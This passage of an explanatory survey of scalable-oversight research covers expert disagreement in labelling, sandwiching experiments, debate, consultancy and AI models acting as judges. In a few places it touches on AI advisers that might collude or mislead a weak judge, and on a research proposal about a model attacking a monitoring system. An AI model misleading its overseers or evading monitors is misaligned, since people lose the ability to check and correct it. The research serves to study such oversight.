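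The researchers also looked for what predicted an initial disagreement and what predicted that it would last. The table converts their results into odds ratios, so 2.0 means the odds were twice as high. A dash means no clear effect.

| | Odds of disagreeing at first | Odds of a disagreement persisting |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members differed in experience | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| They worked in different places | 1.4 | 1.6 |
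| They held different credentials | – | 0.4 |
| They used different frequency filters on screen | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| They stretched the signals to different heights | 1.2 | – |
| Patient had Parkinson's disease | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Patient had Alzheimer's disease | 1.3 | – |
| Patient had sleep apnoea | – | 0.6 |
| The brain signal was complex overall | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The signal changed a lot within the 30 seconds | – | 1.7 |

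Two rows illustrate the difference between a weak judge and a question without a clear answer. Experts who had stretched the signals to different heights on their screens disagreed more at first, but those disagreements were no more likely to last, as we would expect if the display had misled an expert who then changed their mind on hearing the others' reasons. Experts did not disagree more at first about signals that changed within the 30 seconds, but those disagreements were harder to resolve.

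In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues suggest that such stretches might be hard because the brain can take minutes to pass from one stage to the next, and different parts of it can be in different stages at once. Technologists still have to choose a single label, and there may be no right one for a stretch in the middle of such a change.

The table is weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests, because only three patients had each condition and each patient had a different panel. The figure for Parkinson's disease may therefore reflect three panels that happened to argue more.

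By far the strongest predictor of a lasting disagreement was that only some panel members had cited a particular feature of the signal. When only some cited slow waves, the odds of a case staying unresolved were more than 150 times as high. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as a sign of unclear guidelines. That inference is partly circular, because the guidelines link each feature to a stage. Experts who choose different stages will usually cite different features, whatever the cause of their disagreement.

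### Retinal photographs

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage from diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three agreed. This rule guaranteed agreement, so the useful evidence is what the specialists changed and why.

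After discussion, the three specialists classed 210 photographs as showing moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each had identified between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote would have identified 88%, missing 25 photographs that the group classed this way only after discussion. In 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no disease at all.

The specialists set the standard themselves, so these figures show how far they moved from their first grades but don't prove that the final grades were right. Still, the causes of error suggest that many of the changes were corrections. When the researchers compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, they found 193 differences, and a retina specialist examined each one. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook. Another 20% concerned marks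 that might be damage or dust on the lens, which a doctor can often tell apart by looking again at the right spot.

Other disagreements arose because the grading scale had grey areas, not because a specialist had overlooked something. For example, the scale didn't settle whether a photograph with many small bleeds shows moderate or severe disease. These disagreements ended once the three specialists agreed on more precise definitions, which made such questions answerable.

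### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Research proposals are harder to check than photographs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 short proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, had written three for each of 45 questions.

Four researchers judged the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They gave each one an overall score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the work of a full-time safety researcher, and rated their confidence in their feedback on that question as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, and then both members revised their scores.

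Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two *held-out* researchers, a pair who had discussed the same proposals separately. They did not count agreement within a pair, because two people who have just talked will agree more.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
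| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper's main result is that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but this compares all the judgements before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, and both figures are about the level of a coin toss. Counting only the confident judgements raises agreement from 53% to 59% before any discussion. The remaining rise, from 59% to 68%, is based on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, so few that chance could explain it. One researcher supplied 30 of those 58 and agreed with the other pair on only 62% of them.

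The nine points, if real, could come from better judgements or from researchers judging more accurately how confident to be. A researcher whose partner objects to their preferred proposal may still prefer it but no longer call the preference strong. The preference then moves to a lower row of the table, and agreement in the top row rises even though nobody has changed which proposal they prefer. Agreement in the weak and medium rows did fall, as expected under this explanation.

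Baig and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that talking helped. They averaged each researcher's scores with the partner's, using the confident judgements from before the discussion. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than without averaging, so averaging alone does not explain the 68%. This comparison also rests on small numbers.

### How the filtered benchmark reaches 77%

The researchers then built a test for AI models from the judgements most likely to be shared. They kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, many of which compare proposals that answer different questions. The gold label for each pair is that researcher's preference, and one person supplied about 40% of the labels.

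Baig and colleagues wanted to estimate how often people would agree with the gold label, but often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. They therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pairs, and checked whether the proposal preferred by the gold label had the higher drawn score. Leaving out seven ties, it did 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

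The 77% agreement is for clear cases, since the filters removed close calls and hesitant judgements. Even for clear cases, the figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers justified the filters by their effect on agreement and then measured agreement on the same ratings.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the gold labels, and most of the others were indistinguishable from guessing. Poor labels explain little of its shortfall, because it scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the held-out researchers' votes supported the gold label.

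Part of the problem was that the models kept rewarding proposals for how well they answered the question behind them, although the instructions told both people and models to ignore this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions and only 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the second figure to 47%, but there were only 18 same-question pairs. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the held-out researchers had each discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models judged alone.

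### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements, group their causes and assign each disagreement a main cause. These causes can be sorted into the three cases, though none fits perfectly.

| Main cause | Share | Most likely case | Why this is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Weak judge | The proposal may have been badly written |
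| One did not know of earlier work | 9% | Weak judge | How much overlap makes an idea stale is partly taste |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Weak judge | The instructions said to ignore this, but the question may have had two readings |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Uncheckable in practice | A rewrite might settle it, or the confusion may itself be a reason for a low score |
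| They had different empirical expectations | 23% | Uncheckable in practice | A specialist may already know the answer |
| They weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Indeterminate | One weighting may serve the stated goal better |
| Other causes | 19% | Unknown | The category is a mixture |

By this classification, 31% of the disagreements point to weak judges, 29% to questions the researchers could not check, and 21% to questions with more than one acceptable answer, so no single remedy would deal with most of them.

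Disagreements about empirical expectations are the hardest to attribute to either weak judges or unverifiable tasks. One proposal would test whether an AI model finds it easier to attack a monitoring system after seeing records of its own earlier work inside it. A few weeks of experiments could settle a disagreement about whether a current model shows this effect, but no experiment available today can settle how a much more capable future model would behave. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities, which treats these disagreements as a problem of weak judges. This should help with disagreements about current models but may do little for those about future ones.

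A disagreement can also have more than one cause. In one of the recorded discussions, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while her partner cited earlier research and thought it lacked novelty. She had not seen any relevant papers. She then gave that proposal and his favourite equal scores, while he still scored his favourite slightly higher. Her unfamiliarity with the literature suggests that she was a weak judge, but they also disagreed about how much novelty matters in a foundational experiment, and reading the papers would not necessarily have changed that.

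If misreading and unfamiliarity with the literature account for about a quarter of the disagreements, and discussion corrects both, agreement with the other pair should have risen across the board, but it didn't. Perhaps the corrections were too small to reverse many preferences, or the two members of a pair persuaded each other of things that the other pair never heard.

### Whether people simply give in

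The main objection to the design is that raters may converge because of social pressure, in which case a resolved disagreement is not evidence that anyone was wrong.

There are signs of this among the sleep experts. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists label 1,920 stretches alone and then meet in person to discuss 30 on which they had disagreed. The technologists could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached unanimity on all 30. Two of them had originally given labels that agreed moderately with the final ones (kappa of 0.63 and 0.50), but the third's original labels matched the final ones no better than chance (0.02). That person was not an unusually poor scorer, having agreed with the other two across the full set about as well as they agreed with each other.

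Some of this unanimity had good grounds, since three of the cases were resolved once the experts had settled an earlier stretch of the same recording. But when Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues held similar meetings while preparing their larger study, they noticed that the most dominant experts, and those who seemed most expert, swayed the others. They therefore hid everyone's identity and moved the discussion into writing. The anonymous panels left 37% of their disputes unresolved, compared with none of the 30 discussed in person. That gap may be due partly to anonymity and partly to the experts having no chance to reply.

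An "irresolvable" option gives people an acceptable way to keep disagreeing, but the 30 unanimous cases show that people may not use it in front of their colleagues. A private final answer probably matters more. The crowdworkers had both, but they also had a reason to agree, since the researchers had offered a bonus whenever a whole group chose the correct answer. The raters of the LMCA philosophy dataset relied instead on an instruction to change a score only for a reason.

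Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues tested for conformity directly. Among 136 crowdworker groups that began two against one, about half ended with everyone holding the majority's view. The rest stayed divided or went over to the dissenter. The researchers conclude that their method discouraged groupthink, but a rate near one half doesn't show this. In World A, the majority in a two-to-one split is right 85% of the time, so an honest discussion would usually end in its favour. On a soup question, an honest discussion would change nobody's answer. The observed rate falls between these two outcomes, and nobody knows how many cases of each kind there were. Better evidence comes from the 26 workers who saw the others' votes without discussion. If people had been following the majority, these workers' answers should have become more accurate too, but they did not detectably improve.

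The most useful check is to compare a group's verdicts with those of a held-out group. Suppose that groups of three discuss the items in World B and each group adopts the view of its most stubborn member. Every group ends up unanimous, but two groups will match on only 74.5% of items, the same rate as two individuals who never discussed them, because pressure within a group cannot by itself make separate groups agree.

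However, it can make them agree about questions with right answers. If the lone dissenter in World A always gives in, agreement between groups rises from 74.5% to about 89% because the other two raters are usually right, even though nobody has learned anything. A rise in agreement between groups is therefore a sign that the judges were making mistakes, but it doesn't show that the discussion exposed those mistakes. To show that, researchers have to compare the discussion with a plain vote or average, as Krause and colleagues did when they found the 25 photographs that a majority vote would have missed.

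The retinal grades do well on this test. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three specialists each graded the same 499 photographs and discussed their disagreements. One panel met in person and four worked remotely, taking turns. The remote panels' final grades agreed with the in-person panel's at kappas between 0.92 and 0.96, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences most. Many of the photographs were probably easy, which raises the figure, but panels swayed by dominant members would still have disagreed on the hard ones. The TASTE researchers' judgements did not pass as a whole, since agreement between pairs stayed at about half unless the researcher was confident.

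Separate groups can still make the same mistake. Krause's specialists also looked for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph does not show the swelling directly, so they inferred it from fatty deposits nearby. Five panels could agree perfectly about the deposits and all be wrong about the swelling. A scan of the retina's depth would show whether the swelling was there.

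## Sandwiching experiments: weak judges on questions with known answers

Researchers can test judges using only questions whose answers the researchers already know. They withhold the answers from the judges and count the judges' mistakes directly instead of inferring them from disagreement.

The best-known design of this kind is *sandwiching*, which *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed as practice for supervising AI systems that know more than any human. An AI model's ability at some task falls between those of two groups of people, and researchers try to help the less capable group judge as well as the more capable one. In one of Cotra's examples, people who speak only English and have a dictionary try to train a model to translate into French as well as bilingual people could. In another, people who can't program supervise a model that writes code.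 The help might come from a second model that explains technical terms, from splitting the problem among many people, or from making the first model explain its work in simpler language.

The experts score the result at the end but must not help produce it. A reader of Cotra's post insisted that no data from the experts should enter the training, and Cotra agreed. If it did, a good result might only reflect the experts' knowledge.

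Since every question has an answer that experts know, every wrong verdict is a failure of the judge, provided that the answer key is right. Researchers can then vary the help and measure how much of the judges' deficit it removes:

share of the gap closed = (score with help − score without help) / (expert score − score without help)

If laypeople score 50% alone and 70% with help, and experts score 90%, the help has closed half the gap.

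### Exam questions and five-minute stories

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with existing answer keys. The second change matters more here because Cotra had proposed sandwiching for fuzzy tasks with no simple automatic score, such as giving health advice, while Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which can be scored automatically.

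The two tasks made participants weak judges in different ways. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. The QuALITY questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words. Almost any educated adult could answer them with enough time, but the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read and participants had only five minutes.

Each participant answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model and 100 others without it.

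| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Chatting with the model therefore closed about 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is rough because the 90% expert score is the MMLU creators' guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

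Participants found several ways to get reliable information from an unreliable model. On MMLU, they asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, and they restarted the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the story. The model was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, because it tended to invent details. Help from a model may therefore work less well on fuzzier questions, where there is less to look up.

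Bowman and colleagues recruited only five people per task and excluded one from each, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help and so were not weak judges. They acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the help adds nothing. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do when supervising a model on a question with no known answer. When the participants' weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong on 19% of MMLU questions and 12% of QuALITY questions.

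### When the web is not enough

Unlike Bowman's participants, the people who tested GPQA, a set of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, could search the web freely. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% with an allowance for mistakes that came to light afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. Even if the non-experts would only have been guessing without the web, web access closed less than a quarter of the gap between them and the experts.

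These non-experts lacked the skill to use the vast amount of information available to them. A QuALITY reader lacks information rather than skill, and a single well-chosen quotation may provide enough of it.

The experts' own score also shows that the top layer of the sandwich can be unreliable. An expert who disagrees with the answer key may have made a mistake or found a bad question. Many researchers therefore use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This subset is a cleaner test of weak judges, but it leaves out every question that either expert missed.

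### Debate and what the judge lacks

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about passages that the debaters could read and the judges could not. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is correct half the time.

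Debate did better than consultancy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report that judges in the Khan experiments agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time, because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges and tested debate on a wide range of tasks, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was worse at reasoning. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), debate in those cases could do worse than letting the judge answer the question alone. "Weak judge" covers at least two problems, missing information and missing skill, and help with the first may not fix the second. A judge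 who can't see a passage may only need to compare a claim with a quotation, but one who can't follow the physics in a question may read both arguments in full and still not know which step is wrong.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with *open consultancy*, a harder baseline adapted from a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. A judge who always trusts it scores 75% under open consultancy but only 50% under ordinary consultancy. A debate that brings judges to 70% would look much better than ordinary consultancy, even though the judges would do better by always accepting the model's answer. For weak AI judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. It made them more accurate when the model was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

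### Judges who know that the model is usually right

People who supervise a capable model usually know it is capable and may trust it too readily. To study this, Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which they told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. The questions were so obscure that, without help, most participants could do little better than guess. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time.

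In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, as in a one-round debate.

Conversation with the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, still significantly lower than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

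The model's original answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of these right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have gone wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly. In 40 of the 72 successes, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Reading both arguments did make participants more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. Kenton and colleagues found a similar effect with AI judges.

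The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment had two waves, and the group with the list did significantly worse in the first. That difference disappeared in the second, smaller wave, in which participants also earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

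On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. In the version of the paper published in 2026, one participant explains, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, because someone who searches for 20 minutes and finds nothing against an answer has some reason to trust it more, though they will sometimes be misled. Confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so the research helped people distinguish the two cases a little.

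The help was also poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. According to the 2026 version, the null results apply to these simple methods and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

Ten participants did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 and 6 in the two main groups. This is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answers moved people's scores towards its own 75%, since everyone who copied all its answers would get the same score.

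Two of the ten answered 43 and 42 of the 48 questions correctly, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Unless these two already knew the subjects or broke the rules, a non-expert with a web browser could answer most of the questions. In that case, the others were weak judges in the ordinary sense, and they might have gained more from learning to research like the best two than they did from GPT-4's suggestions.

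### Why Bowman's participants beat the model

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from Bowman's experiment to find out why people had outperformed the model there but not in their own experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants relied on the model only when they didn't know the answer themselves.

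A simple calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain on MMLU. Suppose participants know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They will score about 57% on their own, as they did. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, their score will be:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755

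The actual score was 75.4%, which shows that participants could have gained 18 points without detecting any errors in the model's reasoning. It doesn't prove that they followed the rule. The model may have been less accurate on questions that people didn't know, and people may have talked longer because a question was hard.

The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, but participants scored 76.8%. On this task they could check the model's claims against the story, and Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between a conversation's length and its result.

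The strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't. If the model knows everything they know, they will catch none of its mistakes and will score exactly what it would have scored alone. Recchia's experiments used obscure questions to remove this advantage. The results also fit a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. The review found that when the AI was better than the people at a task, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

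### Advisers who settle their own disagreement

Debate forces each AI adviser to defend its position even if the other side has the better argument. Jiang and colleagues instead let the advisers change their minds, in a method they call *disagreement resolution*:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question independently. The researchers keep only questions on which they disagree and exactly one of them is right.
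2. Each adviser reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the premise, step or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the discussion and chooses the final answer.

The judges were two small AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The 620 questions came from three sets of difficult questions, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a five-turn debate and with *double consultancy*, where the advisers argue for their answers without seeing each other's arguments.

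| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set, but debate is easy to beat here. One of the two advisers was always right at the start, so choosing between them by coin toss would have scored 50%.

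The judges had mixed results against a more demanding baseline, the stronger adviser alone. They averaged 67.6% with GLM and Kimi, compared with 64.9% for the stronger adviser, but only 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude, compared with 64.4%. In practice, though, a weak judge may not know which adviser is stronger.

The judge contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from the judge accepting a wrong answer that the advisers had agreed on. Jiang and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method depends so little on the judge when the judge is weak, but they assume that the advisers are honestly looking for the truth. If two advisers shared a mistake or wanted to mislead, a judge who accepts nearly everything they agree on would offer little protection.

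Stronger judges benefited less. In another test, with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution did 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about three points worse for the stronger ones.

Choosing questions on which two capable models disagree also weakens sandwiching's assumption that the correct answers are known. Such questions are more likely to have a faulty answer key or more than one defensible answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that using naturally occurring disagreements makes it harder to guarantee that each question has a well-defined correct answer. They may therefore count some defensible judgments as errors.

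### Moving closer to real work

Other recent experiments use more realistic tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), separate groups of raters checked facts either without help or with one of nine kinds of AI assistance. Eight showed different parts of the AI's work, such as its evidence or reasoning, and the ninth was a one-turn debate. Unlike Bowman's free conversations, varying the help piece by piece can show which part makes a difference.

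*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that a court makes when the defendant does not respond. Participants decided whether each of 12 cases met the legal requirements, and one group also saw an AI's recommendations and citations. They had ten minutes per case, and any requirement they had not reached by then counted as satisfied. A slow reviewer will therefore look too lenient, even if every decision they made was correct. Researchers would have to score the completed decisions separately to tell whether the AI improved people's judgement or only saved them time.

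*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer to Cotra's original idea. A non-expert wants software but can't fully specify it or check the result, and experts assess how well the result matches what the person intended. This extends sandwiching to work without an answer key. But an expert programmer may not know what the user wanted, and two experts may disagree about it. A reader of Cotra's post compared the problem to a business owner who needs a contract. Because the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, the ideal judge would be a business owner who is also an expert in contracts. The reader thought people had faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

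### Questions that no expert can answer

The main objection to sandwiching is that researchers select only questions with known answers. GPQA Diamond is an extreme example, since it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly. This excludes any question on which the experts disagreed because it was ambiguous or because nobody could establish the answer. A method may work perfectly on the remaining 198 questions and still fail on the kind that were removed. Sandwiching can show how much of a judge's deficit some form of help removes, but not whether the same help would work where no expert knows the answer.

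Defenders of sandwiching reply that a question only experts can answer is a fair stand-in for a question today's experts can't answer. A layperson can't check the answer to a GPQA question alone and has to rely on a better-informed model that may be wrong. An expert would be in the same position with a question beyond all human experts. Cotra argues that if a method works in several subjects and for people at several levels of skill, there is no particular reason to expect it to stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

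The reply is convincing for some questions. Suppose an AI produces a proof too long for anyone to understand as a whole, and a second model divides it into steps that a mathematician can check one at a time. Checking a step is the same task whether or not some other expert could have understood the whole proof. A sandwiching experiment would need that expert only to score the result.

Sandwiching is less convincing where the help depends on what experts have already written. Bowman's model could explain facts from medicine and law because it had learned from experts' texts, and Recchia's freelancers could search the web for material that specialists had written. Bowman and colleagues also note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common online, so the model had in some sense already trained on the task. A model that mainly retrieves and explains human knowledge will help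 less when no expert knows the answer.

Some questions also lack the evidence needed to answer them. The AI safety researchers in the TASTE study disagreed partly about the behaviour of future models that are much more capable. An assistant could organise the existing evidence and expose bad arguments, but it could not supply observations of models that don't exist yet.

The reply does not cover indeterminate questions. Another reader of Cotra's post observed that people largely agree on the standards for judging medical advice but not on what it means for an AI to do good things. A sandwiching experiment on a question without agreed standards needs a group of experts whose verdicts count as correct, and choosing that group takes a side. If laypeople who get help then agree with those experts, the help may have corrected the laypeople's errors or only taught them the experts' preferences.

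In a sandwiching experiment, researchers can also use the answer key to see when a method has failed, and then try another. Bowman and colleagues say the eventual goal is a method that works on the first attempt, without such feedback. The people using it would have only their own confidence to judge by, and in Recchia's second experiment participants' confidence rose even when the AI was wrong.

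Cotra suggests several ways to test a method on tasks beyond the level of human experts. One is to give laypeople and experts the same assistance on a task that neither group can judge alone, such as picking stocks better than any analyst. If the assistance works, the experts' greater knowledge should no longer matter, and both groups should train models that behave similarly. But the models might also behave similarly because both groups relied on the same mistaken assistant.

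Cotra's other test uses hindsight. Researchers could train one model on assisted people's judgements of stocks and another on how those stocks performed over the following year, and compare the two. No expert could have known the answers at the time, so this tests the defenders' reply directly, but only on questions whose answers later become known.

Existing data may allow an easier check. Researchers could group questions by the share of experts who answer them correctly and measure how much a given kind of help improves laypeople's scores in each group. If the benefit stays the same as fewer experts know the answer, it is more plausible that the benefit would continue when none do. If it shrinks steadily towards zero, the defenders' reply becomes less plausible. Researchers could not run this check on GPQA Diamond, which contains only questions that both experts answered correctly.

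## What changes when the judge gets stronger or the error is known

Sandwiching experiments change the help a judge receives. Researchers can instead keep the questions and outputs the same and use a stronger judge, with more skill, more time or better tools. Errors that disappear were caused by the first judge's weakness. Some errors usually remain even with the best judge available, and these are harder to explain.

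### One curve with three explanations

In an invented example of the difficulty, four judges of increasing skill answer 1,000 yes/no questions, and a researcher compares their answers with an answer key. On questions the judges can work out, they are wrong 40%, 20%, 5% and 0% of the time. The table shows how often each judge disagrees with the key.

| Invented example | Novice | Graduate | Specialist | Best available judge |
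|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question is sound | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% of questions have two acceptable answers, and the key records one | 42% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| 20% of questions have a right answer that none of the judges can establish | 42% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| The key is wrong on 10% of questions | 42% | 26% | 14% | 10% |

If every question is sound, the errors fall to zero as the judge gets stronger. Otherwise they level off at 10%, and the curve is the same whether the questions are indeterminate, the judges share a limit or the key is wrong. A judge who guesses or picks at random between two acceptable answers matches the key half the time. When the key is wrong, more skilled judges make more apparent errors on those questions, because a judge can match a wrong entry only by making a mistake. The novice disagrees with 60% of the wrong entries, and the best judge disagrees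 with all of them.

The researcher can learn a little more by comparing two of the best judges with each other. They agree on every question if the key is wrong, but on only 90% if they are guessing or choosing between acceptable answers. However, two judges who make the same mistake will also agree with each other and reject a correct key, so somebody has to go back to the questions to find out whether the key or the judges are wrong.

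### Fifteen models as judges

Both the questions and the outputs need to stay fixed, because some wrong answers are much easier to spot than others. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore varied the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the difficulty of the problem separately. It used 14 open language models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

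Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. A problem's difficulty was the average share of attempts that reached the recorded answer. Each model then judged a sample of solutions from all 15 models without seeing the answer key. The judging model wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

The researchers measured how often a judge accepted right solutions and how often it rejected wrong ones, and they averaged the two rates. A judge that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Its average is therefore 50%, the same as a coin toss, even if most of the solutions it sees are right.

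Judges' ability to reject wrong solutions had no clear relationship with problem difficulty, but they accepted right solutions more often when the problems were easier. Case studies suggest this is because judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they tended to get the wrong answer and reject a right solution.

Whether judges caught a wrong solution depended heavily on which model had written it. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving no obvious sign of the error. A developer who upgrades the model and its judge together may therefore see no fall in the judge's errors, even though the new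 judge would do better than the old one on the old model's output.

More capable judges were more accurate overall, but the benefit depended on how hard the problems were. On medium problems, which models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the judges' average accuracy rose steadily with their own problem-solving ability. On hard problems, which models solved 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy soon levelled off at about 65% in mathematics, barely changed with ability in general knowledge, and was below 50%, worse than chance, in logical reasoning.

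All these problems have recorded answers, so their flat curves don't come from a task that nobody can check. But a researcher without the answer key who replaced a small judge with one many times larger and saw no improvement could easily have concluded that the task was impossible to check.

Some of the hard problems may still be faulty. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often models matched the answer key, so a problem with a wrong key looks very hard. A judge who correctly rejects a solution that matches the wrong key is counted as making an error. The general-knowledge problems come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the original questions contain errors. MMLU-Pro's error rate may be higher or lower, but even a few faulty problems would be concentrated among those that almost no model "solves".

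Zhou and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is how current models check answers, not their size. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since their strongest judge was GPT-4o. The hard problems were hard for these 15 models, and a later model that could solve nearly all of them might also be able to check answers to them.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

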